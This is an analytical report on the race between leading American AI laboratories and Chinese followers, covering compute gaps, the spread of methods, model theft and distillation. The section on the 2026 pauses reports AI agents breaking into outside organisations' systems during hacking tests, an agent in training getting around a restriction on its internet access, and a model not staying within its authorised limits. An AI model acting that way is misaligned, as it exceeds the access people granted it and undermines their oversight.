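A follower that knows a method still needs time to train a model with it. If a training run takes three months, a follower that learned everything on the day of the leader's release would finish three months later, and the leader would have made further progress by then. In practice it would take longer, because the follower also has to find out which details matter. Epoch points out that Zhipu AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy what the leaders had found.

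### One method's journey, from o1 to R1

Reasoning training is the best-documented recent case. It teaches a model to write out long working before it answers. The model tries problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and training makes the working that led to correct answers more likely.

In DeepSeek's version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose it writes 16 and four are right. Training adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce reasoning like that in the four right answers and less likely to produce reasoning like that in the other 12. Nobody has to write example solutions or grade each step. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so it needs a good model to start from.

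OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November and released R1 two months later, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. The scores below come from two editions of Epoch's index, whose scores differ by less than a point for the models that appear in both.

| Release | Model | Developer | Index score |
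|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 139.3 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 141.6 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 |

DeepSeek released R1, a full reasoning model, before Anthropic or Google DeepMind had one that could challenge o1. R1 scored higher than o1-mini and lower than the full o1, which was then five weeks old. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

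But Google DeepMind, not DeepSeek, took the record, six and a half months after o1-preview. The new method allowed DeepSeek to get close to the leader with few chips, and Google DeepMind, which had many, to overtake it.

DeepSeek developed at least part of R1's method independently. It had published the group method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it was already working on the problem. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek may also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a copy.

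The four-month delay is probably shorter than OpenAI's real lead, since OpenAI must have had o1-preview working for some time before announcing it. But it may be longer than a method needs to spread. Epoch repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic waited five months before releasing a model that used it, and the dates in the table reflect when companies chose to release their models more than when they learned the method.

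### How fast the compute requirement falls

As methods improve and spread, a given capability takes less compute to reach. The faster this happens, the sooner a follower with few chips can match what the leader has today. Estimates of the speed vary enormously.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Estimates based on finished models' benchmark scores are much higher, from about 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The times below are how long a follower would take to reach today's frontier if its compute stayed the same and only its methods improved.

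| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower with a tenth of the compute | Follower with a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 30 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 8 months |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reasoning training and what a follower learns from other companies' models, so it is too low for a follower trying to catch up. The higher figures include both, but they also include models trained to do well on the benchmarks, so they are probably too high.

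The observed lag of about seven months matches the bottom row of the table. That does not prove the 60-fold estimate is right, because yearly growth in followers' compute also shortens the lag.

Falling requirements favour the follower less than the table might suggest. The table shows how long it takes to match an old result, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. If better methods made AGI ten times cheaper to build, the leader could also afford it sooner. Some improvements help the leader more. For example, the transformer saves a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, according to Epoch.

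### The compute gap

Compute is the main reason to expect the leaders to stay ahead. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

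The think tank calculates that a 16-to-one advantage in compute should produce a lead of only about 13 months, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is where the leader was when its effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute, was a sixteenth of what it is now. A 13-month lead implies that the leader's effective compute grows about 13-fold each year. Fourfold annual growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency would give roughly that rate.

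The actual lag is about 6.5 months, half the 13-month figure. The think tank attributes the difference to distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic also cites talent and loopholes in American export controls, although as a competitor it has an interest in stricter controls.

Chinese developers also depend on the United States for much of the compute they have. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips, smuggle others and rent most of the rest in countries such as Malaysia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to rented servers over the internet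 could have taken months.

The US government can close some of these routes. By late November 2026 it had tightened the rules on renting, and Zhipu AI had reportedly delayed its next models because it could not get enough chips. Chinese factories cannot yet make up the shortage, partly because they lack the most advanced chip-making machines and enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Epoch concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though it does not rule out a breakthrough. Most research compute goes on experiments, so a laboratory with more compute can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, produced modern language models and the first reasoning models. Epoch also considers the possibility that scarcity helps. A laboratory with few chips has to look for ways to save compute. In theory, followers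 should take more gambles, and such a laboratory may try ideas that a richer one would think too risky, since a failed experiment wastes far more compute when the training run is enormous.

The compute gap also explains why American laboratories overtake one another more easily than Chinese laboratories overtake them. The leading American companies can all afford very large training runs, so a good idea or a well-timed release is enough to put one of them ahead. A Chinese company with the same idea still has to obtain enough chips. Epoch expects the gap between the two countries to narrow little in the next two or three years, and is less sure about later years.

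### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. We can compare these pauses with the leads they put at risk.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error stage of training, which includes reasoning training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

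Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. This time it halted other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as work in which those models used tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

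If a two-week pause stopped all progress, it would set a developer back about half a point on Epoch's index, at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Two weeks is less than a tenth of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, but more than a quarter of the seven weeks that a model typically stays in first place. OpenAI probably lost less than two weeks of progress from its pause in August, because much of its other work continued.

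The pause in September could set OpenAI back further. If it stopped all progress for two months, OpenAI would lose more than two points, about the margin by which a new leader typically overtakes the old one. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI still has the model and may learn from it. OpenAI loses income and customer feedback, but competitors cannot study a model they have never seen.

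Nobody has shown that a rival gained from any of these pauses. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in Artificial Analysis's ranking. They held them again in early September, after the first pause, and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late November, Anthropic was still first, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were ahead of the best Chinese model.

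This is weak evidence that the pauses were harmless. A company may release a model months after training it, so the effects of a pause in September might not show until 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their work around the same time, which would hide some of the progress each lost. Chinese companies lost access to chips in the same months, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the American pauses.

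### How a company's lead limits its caution

Anthropic's policy makes caution depend on its position in the race. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

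Because first place changes so often, a laboratory will seldom have a significant lead. When Anthropic took the record in June 2026, its lead was less than a month of progress. A strict reading of the policy would therefore rarely result in a full pause. Anthropic did stop some of its work that summer without a large lead over OpenAI, but pausing some training tasks sets a laboratory back much less than pausing development.

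The revised policy makes Anthropic less likely to lose its lead through caution, because it would pause only when it could do so without falling behind. OpenAI's September pause is better evidence that a leading company may stop work even when a rival is level or ahead, although OpenAI may have had little choice because its own agents had already caused serious incidents.

### Amodei's limit and Qian's reply

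Anthropic's Dario Amodei applied similar reasoning to countries in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants American companies to slow down together so that safety work can keep up. But he argues that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first.

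Amodei's limit on a pause depends on the size of the lead. If American companies are seven months ahead and China keeps its present speed, they could stop completely for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. By the same reasoning, a laboratory acting alone could pause for only weeks, which is why he wants laboratories to act together.

However, China might not keep its present speed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. If half of their progress depends on American models, they would eventually slow to half speed if American companies paused. At that speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. The slowdown would not be immediate, because they could keep learning from American models already released.

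The comparison with a water-skier fails in one respect. Unlike a skier behind a boat, a laboratory that has caught up by copying can then pass the leader with an idea of its own. Epoch makes this point when it says that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog later.

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. In the first, the government limits companies' compute or their use of AI to do AI research. This would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Based on the figures behind the 13-month estimate, halving the leader's compute would set it back only about three months. In the second, companies keep developing models but delay releasing them for an extra six months of safety tests. Chinese developers would then wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow, while the gap between public models would seem to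 shrink.

These calculations support a longer slowdown than Amodei's limit allows, but they rest on uncertain estimates of how much China depends on American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current gap matters less than the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. To estimate that second gap, we would have to separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States.

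Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects to Amodei's argument on different grounds. On a visit to Washington, she asked people how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In effect, she writes, they seem to think larger is always better. If so, the time to slow down will never come, and people will always be able to argue against regulation by citing the need to get further ahead.

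Qian thinks that fears about China go beyond the evidence. Chinese models have consistently been months behind on benchmarks, but people who worry about losing the race point to China's other strengths, such as its electricity supply and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace advanced chips. Qian also says that only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and that Chinese companies rarely share the data on their own platforms with one another.

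She is equally sceptical about talent. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and more researchers move from China to the United States than the other way. Even if that changed, she argues, it would take too long to matter during a slowdown. A government plan to lead the world in AI is evidence of China's ambition but doesn't show that it can build the technology.

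Qian argues persuasively that people exaggerate China's strengths, but Amodei's limit still applies, because the lead is only seven months even if people in Washington are too anxious about it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian could accept his estimate and still ask why the United States should not use some of those months for safety.

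Neither side can say how much of its lead the leader could safely give up by slowing down, because that depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is close, slowing down is riskier for the leader, which would have little time to regain a lost lead, but there is also less time to make the technology safe.

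## Stolen and copied AI technology

A leader can lose its lead without slowing down if a follower takes the technology it has built. Followers learn much from published research and from rivals' former staff. Theft and unauthorised copying could also give them what the leader tries to keep to itself.

### What a follower can take

| What the follower takes | What it gives | What the follower must add | How soon it goes out of date |
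|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The complete model | Chips and software to run it | Within months, as better models appear |
| Training methods | The ability to build similar models | Chips, data and time for training | When rivals discover the method or find a better one |
| Model outputs, for distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A capable model of its own, and chips to train it | Within months |
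| Chip or data-centre designs | Faster or cheaper computing | Factories, engineers, electricity and money | Within a few years |

Weights are the most complete thing to steal, because whoever has them can run the model as its developer does and train it further. But running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At one byte per parameter, one copy fills the memory of about ten Nvidia B300 chips. Although Moonshot had the weights, it ran so short of compute within days of the launch that it stopped accepting new users.

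A thief who has the weights would also need the training methods to learn how the developer produced them. These methods can stay useful for longer than any one model. Developers still use the transformer nine years after Google published it. However, stealing a method saves a follower only the time it would have needed to find the method independently. DeepSeek needed at most a few months after OpenAI's announcement to find a method for reasoning training.

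Hardware designs stay useful for longer because companies run the same chips for years, but they take the longest to exploit. A Chinese company with perfect plans for an American chip would still need a factory that could make it.

### The Google documents

In the best-documented theft of AI technology, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

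In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the espionage charge requires a connection to a foreign state. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

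On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence. Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". In late 2023, months after the period covered by the charges, he also applied to a state programme for attracting talent to Shanghai.

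Ding's seven theft convictions remain. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the usual range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the crime.

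Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had provided Zhisuan's first funding. MiraclePlus denies this in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

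Ding's theft may have done little for Chinese AI. His lawyer told the jury that he never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). However, Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document saying the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. That shows a plan to use what Ding knew, but the plan would have required more chips and money than most start-ups have. Google has also released several new generations of its AI chip since 2022.

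In other cases, stolen secrets came closer to being used. Peter Kisang Kim, a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom, consulted Broadcom's secrets while working for a Chinese start-up. He received eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

American companies have also accused one another of stealing technology. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, and later ran Uber's. Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and he received a pardon in January 2021. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets. It never overtook Waymo and later sold its self-driving division.

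### Model weights

There has been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. The known leaks involved models that were not as good as the best ones at the time. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. A year later, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model.

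The closest known case at a leading laboratory is a break-in at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had read employees' internal discussions of the company's technology but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff about the break-in in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

### The accusations of distillation

Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, so it does not require a break-in. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

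In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Insider reports that Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot.

The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distillation. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens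 (words or parts of words) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

The September statement is an advisory to industry, so no court has tested its claims. Some of its details are wrong or badly described. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

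Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, which suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. But K3 could also have picked up the name from web pages where people had posted Claude's answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation, and that some praised K3's own technical innovations.

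Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, less than seven weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so it must have done most of the work on K3 before Fable was publicly available. Fable's answers could still have improved the last stages of K3's training. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. If so, the extra compute could explain some of K3's performance.

China's commerce ministry called the September claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Associated Press article *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that the technique is neutral and that calling it an attack is a double standard, according to *China dismisses US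 AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation about R1 in more detail. During peer review of their R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some of OpenAI's outputs.

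Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all say so, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records. Beijing rejects the charges but also defends the practice. There is much less public evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

### How much capability distillation transfers

The best measurement comes from DeepSeek's paper on R1. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 training examples, most of them written by R1, and used them to train a much smaller model from Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters. For comparison, it trained the same small model with reinforcement learning instead, so the model had to learn to reason well by trial and error.

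| Test | R1, the teacher | Small model taught by R1 | Small model with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

In mathematics, distillation from R1 closed 78 per cent of the gap between R1 and the small model trained by reinforcement learning. It closed 66 per cent of the gap in programming and 43 per cent in science, and it used much less compute than the reinforcement learning did.

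These figures don't measure how much a Chinese company gains from distilling Claude. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and could use its full written reasoning, which companies such as OpenAI hide from customers. The student model was also far smaller and weaker than R1, and a follower that is already close to the leader has less to gain from distillation.

An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that imitation can look more successful than it is. Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the results highly, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. The two results are compatible because R1's worked solutions teach a student model how to solve problems, while short answers mainly teach it style.

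Copied answers could matter a lot in the final stages of training even if they make up almost none of the total training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens copied from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. But the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported are 20 times as many as the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

The Institute for Progress predicted a 13-month lead from compute. The actual lead was half that, which the institute attributed to distillation. But its prediction was based only on compute, so the difference may also reflect published research, talented staff and errors in the estimate.

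### What the known cases leave out

Successful thieves are the least likely to appear in court records. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Even so, Ding took documents for almost a year, and prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024. A more careful thief might have gone unnoticed, and one who had already moved to China would have been much harder to prosecute.

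Companies that discover a theft also have reasons to keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for over a year after a 2023 break-in. A government that learned of a theft through its own spying might not want to reveal how it knew. If companies discovered half of all thefts and reported half of those, the public would hear about a quarter of them.

Accounts of the known cases may also exaggerate how much a follower gains. Ding had a reason to tell investors that copying Google would be easy, and prosecutors had a reason to stress the value of what he took. American AI companies benefit if the public attributes Chinese progress to copying, because that strengthens the argument for tighter export controls and suggests that their own methods are hard to match. Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, warned that distillation could "close the gap", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese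 AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Stolen files are also less useful to an engineer trying to build something from them than a list of the files suggests.

### How well laboratories protect their models

In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 kinds of attack that could expose weights and proposed five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority. RAND thought laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level. Its advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access.

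Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said the new measures should protect the model's weights against most criminals and other non-state attackers, but it did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 told agencies to help developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders.

Many of the announcements by companies and governments since then concern distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models in April 2026. The White House has promised to give the three companies intelligence on the subject, according to The Next Web. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise laboratories to look for suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Altered answers would make copying less useful,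 but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

Better protection against distillation does little to protect a model's weights. A laboratory has to show customers the model's outputs, while it can keep the weights on its own computers. Distillation is therefore much harder to prevent than theft of the weights, but a single theft would give a competitor more than distillation does.

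### Whether a follower can copy its way into the lead

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", the Associated Press reported. He is right that copying alone cannot put a follower ahead, because a perfect copy is only as good as the original, and the leader has usually made further progress by the time the follower has the copy working. Distillation involves a longer delay than stealing weights, because outsiders can distil a model only once the laboratory lets them use it, often months after the laboratory began using it itself.

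But a follower can do more than copy. DeepSeek found that a model that had learned from R1 improved further with reinforcement learning, so a model is not permanently limited by the one it learned from.

Suppose a follower steals the leader's best unreleased model and then develops it at half the leader's speed. After a year, it is six months behind again. If the leader instead stops for three months immediately after the theft, the follower gets six weeks ahead. The follower could also pass the leader by making a discovery of its own, or by working faster with more compute.

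Copying makes such a discovery more likely if it frees resources for new ideas. For example, a laboratory that spends 80 per cent of its compute on matching the leader has 20 per cent left for new ideas. If copying halves the compute needed to catch up, the laboratory has 60 per cent left, three times as much. The American agencies say that distillation reduces Chinese companies' research and compute costs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, but nobody has published how the companies use the savings.

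Catching up through theft also improves a follower's chance of winning by luck. In the constant-rate race model, a follower with a success rate of 0.25 a year has a 25 per cent chance of beating a leader with a rate of 0.5 a year and a seven-month head start. If theft removes the head start without changing the rates, the follower's chance rises to 33 per cent. For an even chance, the follower would also have to match the leader's rate, which probably requires similar compute.

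Large American rivals are best placed to use stolen technology because they already have the chips. But they are also the easiest for the leader to sue, as Waymo sued Uber. Chinese companies are less exposed to American courts, but they have much less compute. Spying brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by years, but the United States had already built its own.

A follower would gain less from deploying faster than from having more compute. A company that sold a stolen model without safety testing it might earn money and learn from customers sooner, but it would need chips to serve them, as Moonshot found with one of its own models. A government could use the model secretly and not need chips for customers, but it would give up the income and feedback.

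### If the stolen system can do AI research

A follower that steals an ordinary model's weights can use the model but still has to work out how to build the next one. A stolen model that could do AI research might work that out itself, and the follower could then keep improving its AI without stealing anything else.

Compute would still limit how much research the follower could do. If the leader had 16 times as much compute and both used the same share of it to run AI researchers, the leader could run 16 times as many. But a leader with customers to serve might use only a tenth of its compute for this. If the follower used all of its own, the leader would run only 1.6 times as many AI researchers, although both would also need compute to test the researchers' ideas.

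The timing of the theft would also matter more if AI automated research. If the leader progressed three times as fast as a result, a stolen system would fall as far behind in two months as it now would in six. A follower that took two months to get the system running would lose much of the benefit, but one that started within days would get most of the leader's speedup. If the leader then paused to check whether its system was safe, it could lose its lead far sooner than it could today.

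An actor that stole a finished AGI would not be the first to build one, but it might be the first to put one into use if the original developer was still testing the system.

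## Expert judgement on research paths and on who will be first

A follower that copies the leader also takes the leader's research path. Looking for a different path helps only if the leader's path does not reach AGI or reaches it slowly, and experts disagree about whether that is the case.

### Whether scaling is enough

The leading laboratories mostly rely on scaling language models. They train larger models with more compute and data, and improve their methods along the way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the question of whether this will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors checked and revised it.)

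The main argument for scaling is that it has worked predictably. Each time developers double a model's compute, its error in predicting text falls by a roughly constant percentage. If that percentage were 5, halving the error would take about 13.5 doublings, or almost 12,000 times as much compute. Scaling is therefore reliable but needs a lot of compute, which favours whoever has the most chips. At the same rate, however, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 19 per cent higher.

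Predicting text well is not the same as general intelligence. Supporters of scaling answer that models trained to predict text became competent at programming, mathematics and medicine, so they must be learning something general. A more practical worry is that developers may run out of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate more text, but nobody knows whether it can fully replace human writing as training data.

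Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects models that are good at programming and research to help build the next generation of models. In January 2026 he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. If automated research works this well, today's methods don't have to be sufficient for AGI, because the models could help find what is missing.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that training runs costing $10 billion or more will be the best test of scaling. If the resulting models still failed at unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long, multi-step tasks, the case for scaling would be much weaker. Higher scores on familiar benchmarks would not settle the question, because both sides expect them.

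Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, who left to start his own company, thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a model of how the world works, experience of it through the senses, and the ability to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), learns by watching video and predicting an abstract description of what will happen next instead of every detail. If a glass falls off a table, the system should predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

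LeCun would be wrong if a scaled-up language model could plan reliably for weeks in situations unlike those in its training. He could reply that such a system is no longer just a language model, since leading models already learn from images and from trial and error. But the more methods he counts as going beyond language models, the less his view conflicts with what the leading laboratories are doing.

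### A small team with a better method

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses a scenario that would help a follower much more, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects superintelligence to come from a different and far more efficient method than today's language models.

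Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which uses about 20 watts and can learn chess, programming and quantum mechanics, although evolution did not prepare it specifically for any of them. He infers that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that researchers have yet to find. He guesses that once a system using it does anything impressive, superintelligence might take only another 0 to 30 person-years of work, which a team of ten could do in three years or less.

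If Byrnes is right, the leader's data centres offer little protection against being overtaken, and the eventual winner may not appear in any current ranking. The brain is evidence that an efficient method exists, but not that a small team can find it. Researchers have tried to imitate the brain for decades. The leader could also switch to the new method, unless the last stage of development is as short as Byrnes thinks.

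His prediction is hard to test in advance because he expects little warning. A language model that reached superintelligence first would refute it, but several more years without a breakthrough would not.

Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of the argument against scaling, in which current models also cannot invent the designs that would replace them. People would then have to discover those designs, and the leader would benefit much less from running more automated researchers than anyone else.

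### The AAAI survey and the progress since

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents. About two thirds of them worked at universities, and just over half were in North America. Seventy-six per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

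The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent AI researchers in general. Academics can't afford enormous training runs and may hope that ideas matter more than compute, while companies that have spent billions on chips have reason to hope the opposite.

AI models have improved greatly since the survey. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a time horizon of about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate. By spring 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is as far as METR's tasks can reliably measure. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from about 8 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

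These gains are evidence against the view that progress would stall, but the survey did not ask about that. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can often check the answer, and success there may not carry over to running a business or a laboratory. The survey answers also depend on what respondents meant by "current AI approaches". Reasoning training had been public for only about six months when the survey appeared. Someone who regarded it as a new approach could have answered "unlikely" without being surprised by the progress since.

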